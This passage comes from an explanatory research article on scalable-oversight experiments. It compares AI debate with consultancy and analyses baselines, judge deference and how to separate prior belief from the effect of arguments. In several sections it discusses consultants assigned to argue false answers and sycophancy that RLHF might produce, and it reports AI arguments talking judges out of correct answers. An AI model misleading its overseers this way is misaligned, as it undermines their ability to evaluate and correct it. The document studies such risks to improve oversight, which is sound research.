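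The model assumes that whether the judge follows the consultant doesn't depend on whether the consultant is right or on whether the judge's own answer would have been right. The second assumption matters a lot because the judge loses accuracy by giving up answers it knew. Suppose the 67 percent comes from knowing 34 percent of the answers and guessing the rest. If the judge follows the consultant only where it would have guessed, it still scores 67 percent, because the consultant is also right half the time.

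The model also assumes that the judge gets nothing else from the consultant, such as a useful quotation, and that the judge stops deferring when there are two debaters. The second assumption may overstate debate's advantage. A judge who believes whichever debater sounds more confident could lose just as much accuracy in a debate, if confidence is unrelated to being right.

### Do real judges defer this much?

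Two studies that hid a story from the judge show how far real judges are from the extreme case of equal trust.

| Study | Judge | Who argued | Blind | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
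| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled Michael and colleagues' judges 40 percent of the time. The judges' overall accuracy was 74 percent, so they must have accepted right answers about 88 percent of the time, assuming consultants had right and wrong answers equally often. That 48-point gap means the judges learned a good deal from a single speaker. If anything, they were too suspicious of GPT-4 as a consultant, accepting its answer only about 44 percent of the time.

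Debate beat consultancy only when the consultants were people. Its 10-point lead was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and only developed consultancy in June. Consultancy is a much stronger baseline when the consultant lies badly, and with GPT-4 it was 2 points ahead of debate, well within a margin of error of about 12 points.

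Deference could still explain debate's lead over consultancy in the human debates if it made judges ignore good evidence rather than good prior opinions. If a judge who weighed the consultant's quotations without deferring would also have reached 84 percent accuracy, blindly following the consultant on 29 percent of the questions would lower that to 74 percent. In that case, rebuttals would have contributed nothing to debate's lead.

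The judges' mistakes suggest a different explanation. Michael and colleagues found that in about half of the wrong verdicts in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74 percent of human judges' wrong verdicts in consultancies. They attributed only 14 percent to judges being too trusting, meaning that they went along with the consultant without any plausible evidence. In the Orla trial, a judge who was too trusting would simply believe B's defender, while another might ask sensible questions but never see the sentence about the extra fuel. A debate can help the second judge by giving the other side a reason to quote that sentence.

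Judges did better with human debates than with human consultations, even though the debates revealed less of the story, 3.5 percent on average compared with 5.8 percent. The amount of text judges saw therefore can't explain debate's lead.

Model judges come much closer to the extreme case. The judge in the last row of the table was 54 percent accurate, which means it accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. If the rate was exactly 90 percent, the judge accepted about 94 percent of right answers and 86 percent of wrong ones.

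Even so, the comparison with consultancy did not exaggerate debate's benefit in Khan and colleagues' study. Both human and model judges scored higher with consultancy than blind, so debate's lead over consultancy was smaller than its lead over the blind judges. The model's 6-point gain from consultancy could be luck, however. Its blind score was about 50 percent, no better than guessing, so it had no useful prior beliefs to abandon.

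The danger is greater on tasks where the judge can do well alone. Kenton and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy on the tasks without a hidden text, but two of their four judges were less accurate on these tasks after debate than when answering directly. For those two judges, debate beat consultancy only because it lowered their accuracy less. On the questions with images, debate was no better than direct answering, and consultancy was significantly worse than both according to the main text, though an appendix makes an exception of this task when it discusses the difference between debate and consultancy. Without the direct answers, the study would have reported a success for debate on both types of task.

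### Why persuasive consultants lower accuracy

Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, while more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. This finding is one of the main arguments for debate, but arithmetic accounts for part of the contrast.

Let *A* be the share of all assigned consultancies in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer. It is the average of *h*, the acceptance rate when that answer is right, and *f*, the rate when it is wrong. Since *h* can't exceed 100 percent, a high *A* requires a high *f*. For any *A* of at least 50 percent, the judge's accuracy is at most 150 percent minus *A*. That maximum is 75 percent if the judge accepts the consultant's answer 75 percent of the time, 60 percent if the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, and 50 percent if the judge always accepts it.

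A debate has no such limit. When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy always wins and the other loses, so the model's win rate is 50 percent however persuasive it is.

Khan and colleagues plotted judge accuracy against the consultant's win rate. Where the trend was statistically significant, they fitted a line to their results plus one extra point at the end of this range, where the win rate is 100 percent and accuracy is 50 percent. That point is correct by definition, but no consultant produced it, and it helps pull the line downwards.

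The limit doesn't explain the whole decline, because consultancy accuracy can be far below it. Khan and colleagues found that generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right answers. They suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones.

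Two smaller results also fit the idea of a judge who trusts too easily. Majority voting over several verdicts improved accuracy in debate but reduced it in consultancy by up to half a point. Voting can cancel random errors but not a tendency that all the votes share. Running consultancy for more rounds raised accuracy. Both right and wrong consultants became less persuasive as the judge asked more questions, and the formula for *a* implies that the wrong ones lost more persuasiveness.

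### The case for a weak baseline

Michael and colleagues defend the forced lies as a stand-in for behaviour that RLHF might produce without anyone asking for it, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They expect such behaviour to become more common and harder to detect as models get better at arguing. The even split also gives consultancy the same starting odds as debate, because the judge learns nothing just from which answer the consultant supports.

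Assigned consultancy also takes fewer questions to test whether a judge catches errors. If a consultant chooses its own answer and is right 95 percent of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 95 percent and catches no errors. An experimenter would need 1,000 questions to see 50 wrong answers from that consultant, compared with 100 under assigned consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues find it encouraging that debate beats consultancy, but concede that the forced errors probably make consultancy a weak baseline. Both positions seem reasonable, because assigned consultancy is a good test of whether a judge can detect a lie, but beating it is poor evidence that debate informed the judge.

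### When the consultant chooses its answer

In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the consultant, rather than 50 percent of the time. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant chose correctly on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden text, 84 percent of the text questions without one and 71 percent of the questions with images. A judge with 86 percent accuracy on the hidden-text questions would be 36 points above chance but 2 points below a judge who agreed every time without reading.

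Deference now raises the judge's score. If the consultant is right with probability *q*, the earlier formula becomes

*a* = *tq* + (1 − *t*)*b*.

The judge from the first example, which has a blind score of 67 percent and follows the consultant half the time, scores 77.5 percent in open consultancy when *q* is 88 percent, compared with 58.5 percent in assigned consultancy. A debate that informed this judge and raised its score to 75 percent would beat assigned consultancy by 16.5 points but lose to open consultancy by 2.5.

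For comparison, Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer that the debater model gives when asked directly, and its opponent argues for the other answer. They marked which side was the protagonist in debates they had already run, so open debate adds a way to split the results by whether the model's own choice was correct.

Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not, so accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when the consultant was wrong. In open debate, the judge did somewhat worse than in consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much better when the protagonist was wrong. They consider the improvement on wrong choices more important for training, because a judge who is convinced by errors will reward and so reinforce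 them.

Overall accuracy can hide this advantage. Here are some invented scores with the same pattern:

| Protocol | Accuracy when the model chose correctly | Accuracy when it chose wrongly | Overall, if it is right 88% of the time | Overall, if it is right 71% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 20% | 86% | 73% |
| Open debate | 88% | 50% | 83% | 77% |

The judge catches half of the errors in open debate but only a fifth in open consultancy. Consultancy still has the higher overall score when the model is right 88 percent of the time, because the model makes so few errors. With these numbers, debate scores higher when the model is right less than about 81 percent of the time.

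The actual overall scores were higher in consultancy more often than in debate. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, while the weaker judges did better in consultancy.

The results for wrong choices rest on few questions, about 46 with a hidden text and 37 with images. These questions are also unusual. Judges did worse against a wrong consultant in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, and Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. An assigned consultant also has to defend wrong answers to easy questions.

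The results are difficult to use against Roger's argument for open consultancy, which depends on the truth being more convincing than the falsehood. The right and wrong choices concern different questions, so the fact that they were equally convincing doesn't necessarily contradict the argument. A fair test would compare the best case for each answer to the same question.

### Hearing both sides without a debate

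A judge in a debate reads evidence for both answers, can compare the two cases directly, and sees each side's reply to the other. Consultancy usually offers none of this, so comparing debate with ordinary consultancy can't show which of these features helps. Arnesen and colleagues separated their effects by also testing two stronger forms of consultancy.

Single consultancy is the study's version of the assigned protocol. One consultant gives two speeches for its answer, and the judge can't ask questions. Ensembled consultancy uses two single consultancies, one for each answer. The judge assesses them separately, and the experimenters average the resulting probabilities. In double consultancy, the judge sees both sets of speeches together, but the consultants never see each other's arguments, so they can't reply to them.

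Averaging a judge's estimates after it hears each side separately cancels its tendency to trust the speaker. Suppose Orla's judge would give answer A a 60 percent chance of being correct before hearing any arguments. It raises this to 85 percent after hearing only A's defender, and lowers it to 35 percent after hearing only B's. The judge sides with whichever consultant it hears, so it scores 50 percent on this question in single consultancy. But the two estimates average to 60 percent, which matches the judge's original estimate and favors the correct answer, A.

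Arnesen and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama3-8B, as a debater and, separately, as a consultant, and tested it on 433 questions from QuALITY's HARD subset. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge had agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, so they first trained the judge on human verdicts to make it agree less often.

| Protocol | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
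|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points, but 7 of those points also appear in double consultancy, where neither side rebuts the other. Hearing the other side in a separate session accounts for 4 of the 7, and seeing the two cases together accounts for the other 3. Some of the 4-point gain may come from averaging two noisy judgements. A blind run on the same questions would show how much of the 72 percent came from opinions the judge already held.

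The remaining 2 points aren't clearly due to rebuttal either. The consultants in all three versions had trained to win single consultancies, while the debaters had trained to win debates, and they learned to use quotations differently. After training, the debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70 percent fewer, although the consultant's trend was barely significant. Almost all the quotations in the trained consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. The judge was as accurate in debates with one speech per side, which leave no chance to reply, as in debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation didn't yet play a role in their judge's decisions.

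The results are more favourable to debate when questions are split by difficulty. A question counts as harder if the debater model, before its final stage of training, chose to defend the wrong answer. Debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points on these questions, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. Rebuttal might matter most when the model's own judgement is wrong, which is when it would be useful for oversight. But only about 147 questions are in the harder group, so the difference could be due to chance.

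The effect of training is better evidence for debate than the 2-point lead. As the debaters learned to win, judge accuracy rose by 4 points, even though they weren't rewarded for making the judge accurate. Consultants also learned to win more often, but with no clear effect on accuracy. The debaters' improvement carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge much better than the consultants' did (the correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants). Apparently, the consultants had learned what convinces one particular judge.

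### Scoring the incentive for truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, Sudhir and colleagues propose evaluating protocols by the agent score difference instead of accuracy. This is how much higher an AI system scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. The measure suits protocols meant for training, because the system will learn to give whichever answer scores higher.

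Suppose a system earns one point whenever the judge picks its answer. In assigned consultancy, the difference is *h* − *f*, which equals 2*a* − 1. In a debate, the side with the correct answer wins with probability *a* and the side with the wrong answer wins with probability 1 − *a*, so the difference is also 2*a* − 1. With this reward, the new measure therefore ranks the two protocols in the same order as accuracy does.

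The two measures give different results for open consultancy. A judge who always agrees with the consultant can be 88 percent accurate, but the difference is zero because a false answer would have earned the same reward as a true one. The measures can also differ if the reward depends on the judge's stated probability. A judge who moves from 60 to 90 percent confidence in the correct answer increases the reward for a true answer without becoming more accurate.

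A judge's prior opinions also affect this measure. Without hearing any arguments, a judge with 67 percent accuracy rewards a true answer 67 percent of the time and a false one 33 percent of the time, a difference of 34 points. If the judge follows an assigned consultant half the time and their prior opinion the other half, the difference falls to 17 points. A debate that teaches the judge nothing leaves it at 34, so debate still beats consultancy. That advantage is real for training, because the system has a stronger reason to give the true answer. To find out whether the debaters' arguments contributed to it, experimenters would have to subtract the 34 points that come from the judge's prior opinions.

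## How can a study separate prior belief from the effect of the arguments?

To separate prior belief from the effect of the arguments, experimenters have to measure what judges believe before they read the arguments. They can test a separate group that doesn't see the arguments, or ask each judge for an answer before and after reading them.

If a separate group of judges answers without arguments, the judges who read a debate have not already committed to an answer. But the two groups may differ by chance, and comparing their scores shows only the net gain in accuracy. Asking the same judges before and after they read the debate also shows which verdicts changed, so experimenters can count the wrong answers that the arguments corrected and the right answers that they made wrong.

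### Before and after on COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half were sceptics who believed that it was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in the 448 debate sessions and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in the 448 assigned consultancy sessions.

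The two groups of judges were almost equally accurate before the debates, at 64.2 percent for the mainstream group and 62.0 percent for the sceptics, and both gained about 7 points afterwards. The judges' general views evidently had little effect on how accurately they judged these claims, so the study is a weaker test of overcoming false beliefs than its choice of judges suggests.

The way judges were selected also weakens the comparison with consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The similar starting scores show that these judges didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of debate's 10-point lead could come from this selection. The gain with debate doesn't depend on the comparison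 with consultancy, but it was still measured in a selected and practised group.

### Starting half the judges with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues also sorted judges by belief, but used beliefs directly relevant to the questions. They analysed responses from 507 people in five conditions. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks there are no supersonic aircraft will tend to pick the second, which is false.

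The participants already held these beliefs. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and where one group was too large they removed some of its responses at random. The consultancy condition still had 48 people who held the true belief and 32 who held the false one. Giving the two groups equal weight barely changes the result, from a fall of 2.5 points to a fall of 2.6.

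Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people who read a debate, and went from 51.25 to 48.75 percent among the 80 who questioned a consultant. Confidence rose in both groups, but it rose more in the consultancy group, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, even though that group's accuracy hadn't improved.

The percentages in the two papers are detailed enough to work out how many verdicts changed in each direction:

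| Study and protocol | Right before | Right to wrong | Wrong before | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 283 | 43 (15%) | 165 | 74 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 275 | 85 (31%) | 173 | 79 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

In both studies, consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did. Judges were more accurate with debate because it changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. This is direct evidence that a consultant can talk a judge out of a correct opinion, the loss described in the previous section. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a consultant argued against a judge who was right, the judge gave up the correct answer about half the time (71 of 140 sessions).

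Some verdicts would probably change without any arguments, since a person who guesses twice will often guess differently. Rahman and colleagues' judges changed their answer in 14 percent of the sessions in which the consultant agreed with their first answer. A control group that answers twice with nothing to read in between would show how many of these changes are noise.

### An unlucky start

Before reading any arguments, people in Carro and colleagues' debate condition were 10 points below those in the consultancy condition. After the arguments they were 9 points ahead, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. Part of the 16-point gain may therefore have occurred because the debate group started low by chance.

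Two of the other conditions provide a check because people in them, as in the debate group, read a debate and answered again before any discussion with others. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. After the debates, 58 answers changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a split that would be very unlikely by chance (*p* below 0.001). The gain is 10 points, compared with 16 in the debate group alone, but the evidence for it is stronger, and the final score is now clearly above 50 percent.

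The evidence that debate beats consultancy remains weak. The combined debate groups gained about 13 points more than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15. Settling the question would require a larger consultancy group.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. Discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy in the all-human groups, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. When the researchers combined individual verdicts into 72 groups of three, the majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent after. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 45.8 and 65.3 percent. But these votes reuse the same people's answers, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works. A majority vote also exaggerates small shifts around 50 percent. If three independent judges are each right 58.6 percent of the time, their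 majority is right 63 percent of the time, very close to the observed 62.5 percent.

### What balanced beliefs do to the gain

Balancing the judges' prior beliefs ensures that some judges start with false beliefs the debate could correct, while others start with true beliefs it could weaken. The starting score then depends partly on the study's design, because the experimenters decide how many misinformed judges to include.

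In the debate condition, people with the true general belief went from 61.7 to 70.2 percent, a gain of 8.5 points. Those with the false belief went from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, a gain of 24.4. The overall gain is an average of the two, weighted by the size of each group. If 80 percent of the judges had held the true belief, it would have been

0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 24.4 ≈ 11.7 points.

If only 20 percent had held it, the gain would have been about 21 points, even with the same debates and the same effect on each kind of judge. Applying the result to a real group of supervisors therefore requires the gain for each kind of judge and an estimate of how many supervisors are misinformed. Both gains are rough estimates here, because each is based on fewer than 50 people and neither is significant by itself after correction for multiple tests.

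### Does stating an answer make a judge defend it?

A judge who has stated an answer before reading the arguments may defend it, either to seem consistent or because the answer affects how they read the arguments. Judges would then switch less often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. A before-and-after study could therefore understate how many errors a debate corrects and how many a misleading consultant causes.

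In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 people 48 difficult questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, people stated how likely they thought each answer was, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. After the research, they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

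That makes the worry about stated answers more plausible, but doesn't test it. The answer people became attached to was the model's, and they had good reason to trust a model that was right 75 percent of the time. They also moved less towards its answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Some of the misplaced confidence may not be bias, since the online evidence may also be misleading on questions that mislead GPT-4.

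Other results suggest that people give up their stated answers quite readily. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people wrote down their best guess before talking to a model, and their accuracy still rose from about 55 to 71 percent. Rahman and colleagues' judges switched sides in 60 percent of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them. Neither result shows how many more would have switched if they hadn't stated an answer first.

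To test whether stating an answer before the debate affects the final answer, experimenters could add a group that answers only after reading the debate. Suppose judges who answer twice go from 60 to 70 percent accuracy, and judges who answer only after the debate reach 76 percent. If the experimenters assigned people to the groups at random and the difference is too large to be luck, then stating an answer first lowered final accuracy by 6 points. Psychologists use a fuller version called the Solomon four-group design, which adds a group that answers twice without the debate and one that answers once without it. With all four groups, experimenters can measure the effect of the debate, the effect of answering early, and whether one changes the other.

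In another approach, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. These judges had no earlier answer to the second question that they might defend. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, the new question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question and 58.4 percent on the second, which was almost the same as the final score in the ordinary debate condition. The rise isn't statistically significant, and the second question may have been easier or harder than the first.

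Most of the problem goes away when the judge is a language model, because experimenters can ask for the blind answer in one session and show the debate in a new one. The model then has no record of its earlier answer, but the experimenters can still compare its two answers to each question.

A before-and-after design also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of anything else that happens between the two answers. In the study with online research, ten people who worked without help from AI got 73 percent of the questions right, compared with 73 and 74 percent in the two groups that had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small, but the result suggests that much of the improvement in the main groups could have come from searching the web.

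### How much room does the starting score leave?

A low starting score leaves many errors to correct, while a high one leaves many right answers to spoil. If the arguments correct a share *u* of the judge's wrong answers and spoil a share *v* of the right ones, the gain over the blind score *b* is

(1 − *b*)*u* − *bv*.

For the 324 people who read debates in Carro and colleagues' study, *u* was about 35 percent and *v* about 16 percent. Starting from 48.5 percent, that produced a gain of 10 points. If the same rates applied to a judge who started at 85 percent, the result would be

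0.15 × 35 − 0.85 × 16 ≈ −8 points.

The same rates of changing answers that help a judge who starts near 50 percent would lower this judge's accuracy to about 77 percent. At these rates, debate stops helping once the starting accuracy is above about 69 percent.

Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (*p* = 0.068), which is close to what the human rates predict. The fall could be due to chance, and even if it is real, it doesn't show the model is worse than people at judging debates. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, much better than those rates predict.

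The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same at every starting score, which is unlikely. A judge who is right 85 percent of the time probably knows many of the answers, and it should be harder to talk someone out of an answer they know than out of a guess. If so, a judge with a high starting score should lose less accuracy than the formula predicts.

Carro and colleagues also gave models more room to improve by instructing them to hold a true or a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained nothing from debate when it started at 91.8 percent accuracy, but it went from 50.3 to 60.1 percent when half of the runs began with a false belief. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that debates are useless to this model. GPT-5.2, however, gained only 1 point under the same instructions, and its accuracy fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent in the runs where it was told to hold the false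 belief.

A belief that comes from an instruction may not behave like a real one. The prompt instructed the model to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model may see these instructions as conflicting. If the model keeps a false belief, the debate may have failed to persuade it, or it may only be following the instruction to answer from the assigned point of view.

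### Removing questions the blind judge gets right

Another way to leave room for arguments to improve the judge's accuracy is to remove every question that the judge answers correctly without them. But the judge may have guessed some of those answers, and it might get some of the remaining questions right if asked again without arguments.

An invented example has 200 questions. On each attempt, the judge has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly for half of the questions and a 40 percent chance for the other half. The experimenters give it one blind attempt at each question, remove the questions it gets right, and ask it the rest again without any help.

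| Questions | Number | Right at first attempt, so removed | Left | Right at second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of being right | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 40% chance of being right | 100 | 40 | 60 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

On the 80 remaining questions, the judge goes from 0 to 50 percent without any help. This is regression to the mean, because the filter selects questions on which the judge was unlucky, and that bad luck doesn't carry over to its second attempt. If the judge read debates before its second attempt and scored 56 percent, the debates would have added 6 points, not 56.

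Recchia and colleagues had a similar problem with the model that people questioned in their earlier experiment. They had chosen the questions so that the model's answer, recorded in advance, was wrong for one in four. Afterwards they read the 72 conversations in which a person had reached the right answer even though the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer. Because the 72 include only conversations in which the person reached the right answer, 20 in 72 isn't the rate at which the model changed its answer in general. Still, even a strong model clearly doesn't always repeat its recorded mistake when it discusses the same question again.

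Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for six of the 200 questions, and the judge knows the true answer to all six. The judge's answers are marked wrong, so the filter keeps those questions, and their share rises from 3 percent of the full set to 7.5 percent of the filtered one. A debate that confirms the true answer to any of them will then be scored as a failure.

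Experimenters who need a filter can make it more reliable by collecting several blind attempts at each question. A judge who guesses between two answers has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the same question right five times in a row. So removing only the questions that the judge gets right every time takes out the ones it knows and keeps most of the ones it guessed. A model set to give its most likely answer may give the same response each time, so experimenters should vary the order of the options or the wording of the prompt. People remember their earlier answers, so repeated attempts have to come from different people.

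A different judge can also filter the questions. Hurried readers selected QuALITY's hard questions, and their lucky and unlucky guesses are unrelated to a new judge's. The new judge can still score well above 50 percent blind on those questions, as Radhakrishnan's did. With either filter, the experimenters need fresh blind attempts on the remaining questions.

Experimenters often don't need to filter the questions. They can keep the full set, get a verdict on every question with and without the debate, and apply a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the verdicts that changed. If debate corrects 12 answers and makes three correct ones wrong, the *p*-value is 0.035 whether the set has 50 questions or 500. Reporting both counts alongside the gain in percentage points helps, because easy questions dilute that gain. Filtering then mainly avoids running debates on questions where little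 is likely to change.

### Fictional and newly written material

If the questions are about newly written fiction, a judge can't already know the facts or remember the story or the answer key. This works only until the stories get into the training data of later models, so experimenters have to keep them private or write more. Judges can still guess from a general sense of how such stories go, or from cues in the wording of the answers.

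Carro and colleagues matched each false statement to the true one in length and level of detail, but their statements still contain such a cue. For all ten topics, the true general statement is that a technology or discovery exists or is making progress, and the false one denies this. A judge who always chose the more optimistic general statement would get all ten right, and many of the specific statements follow the same pattern. People seem not to have noticed it, since their accuracy started near 50 percent and each person saw only one topic. Models started much higher, most likely because of their factual knowledge, but the pattern may also have helped them.

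Experimenters can change what is true in a story, which they can't do with real facts. They could write two versions of Orla's story, one in which the call is a recording and one in which she is short of fuel, and use the same question and the same two answers for both. A blind judge sees the same words either way. Whichever answer it prefers is right for one version and wrong for the other, so its expected blind score across the two is 50 percent.

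Any reliable gain over 50 percent would then have to come from the debates. The judge may still start with a strong opinion, and comparing the two versions would show how much harder it is to establish the less likely answer through debate. The main difficulty is writing the versions, because each has to give the losing side enough material to argue with.

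## Why does free-form judging have no comparable baseline?

Free-form judging has no comparable baseline because experimenters usually can't remove the arguments and leave the judge with the same choice. In free-form judging, an AI system writes its own answer, such as a program, a proof or a research plan, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Experimenters can measure several things that resemble a chance score or a blind score, but none is an equivalent baseline.

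### What two options supply

On two-option questions like the one about Orla, a judge who guesses scores 50 percent on average. The judge also knows that one of the two answers is correct, so a reason to doubt the fuel explanation is a reason to believe the recording explanation. The experimenters get a blind score by showing the judge both answers without any quotations.

Suppose an AI system reads the story and writes: "Orla refuses to land because the call is probably a recording. The same cough recurs at the same second every night, and she has more fuel than the gauge shows." The judge has to say whether this answer is correct.

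In free-form judging, the share of correct answers depends on the AI system, so a judge who accepts every answer can score well above 50 percent. The experimenters could discard correct answers until half of those remaining were wrong, but they would have to mark every answer first, and the judge would then be overseeing an unusually error-prone system.

The judge also sees only one answer. It may rate the recording explanation as plausible even if another explanation is better, and rejecting that explanation doesn't identify the right answer.

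The experimenters could still cut this answer to its first sentence, leaving out the cough and the fuel, because the conclusion is short and the evidence comes after it. The same cut wouldn't work for a proof or a program, since a proof without its steps is only a claim that the theorem is true, and a program can't be split into an answer and the reasons for believing it.

### Three substitutes on the same tasks

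Elasky and colleagues provide enough data to compare three possible substitutes. In each of their five pairings, a stronger model writes an answer and a weaker one judges it. Three pairings use 976 competition programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, where an answer is correct if it passes hidden tests. The other two use 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the final grid exactly.

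| Model that answers | Judge | Task | Judge solves the task alone | Judge accepts every answer | Judge sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 67.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | 65.2% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 62.5% | 75.8% |
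| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 60.5% | 63.0% |

The fourth column shows the share of tasks the judge solves, and the last two show the share of verdicts that are correct. These three figures can differ by more than 60 percentage points for the same judge.

### Letting the judge solve the task

When the judge has to produce its own answer, guessing scores almost nothing. If each cell can take one of ten colours, even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible fillings, and a random program won't pass hidden tests. A solving score therefore contains hardly any luck, much less than a two-option score does.

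The judge's solve rate measures whether it can produce a correct answer, not whether it can recognise one. Gemini 3 Flash solves one puzzle in eight, yet it correctly judges about three quarters of the answers it sees. It can't be doing this by solving each puzzle and comparing grids alone. If it accepted only answers that matched its own, it would correctly accept at most the 12.5 percent it can solve. Even if it also rejected every wrong answer, which make up 37.5 percent of the total, it would be right only 50 percent of the time.

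Using the solving score as a baseline would greatly exaggerate the benefit of debate. After debate, Gemini 3 Flash labels 91.7 percent of answers correctly. That is 79 points above its solving score but only 16 points above its accuracy when given the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues treat the solving score as a rough measure of task difficulty, which seems the right use for it.

### Accepting every answer

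A judge who accepts every answer scores the share of answers that are correct. This takes no ability, but the score can't replace 50 percent as a common baseline because it depends on the answers being judged. It is 73.7 percent for Qwen3.5-122B's programs and 60.5 percent for Opus 4.6's grids.

Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. To calculate it, start with the verdict "correct". Its precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and its recall is the share of the truly correct answers that receive it. F1 combines the two:

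F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The verdict "incorrect" has an F1 of its own, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two.

Suppose 73.7 percent of answers are correct and the judge accepts them all. The verdict "correct" has a precision of 0.737 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.85. The judge never gives the verdict "incorrect", so the F1 for that verdict is zero. Their average, macro-F1, is about 0.42. If 60.5 percent of answers are correct, the F1 for "correct" is about 0.75 and macro-F1 is about 0.38. In general, if a share *p* of answers is correct, a judge who accepts every answer has an accuracy of *p* and a macro-F1 of *p*/(1 + *p*).

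So macro-F1 stops this judge from looking good, but the judge's score still depends on the model it oversees. Scores also vary with how a judge guesses. When 73.7 percent of answers are correct, a judge who tosses a coin gets a macro-F1 of about 0.47, and one who always rejects gets about 0.21. On a large set of answers, the most a guesser can expect is 0.5, by accepting at random exactly as often as answers are correct. By contrast, every guesser can expect 50 percent in a balanced two-option test.

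*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, avoids accuracy for another reason. A protocol can make a judge more willing to accept answers, and raw accuracy can hide whether the judge's mistakes are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. Opus 4.5 accepted 66 of 119 answers when it saw only the answer, and 102 after open consultancy. Of the 36 extra acceptances, 22 were right and 14 were wrong. Accuracy rose from 63.0 to 69.7 percent, partly because most of the answers were correct, so accepting more of them tended to raise the score.

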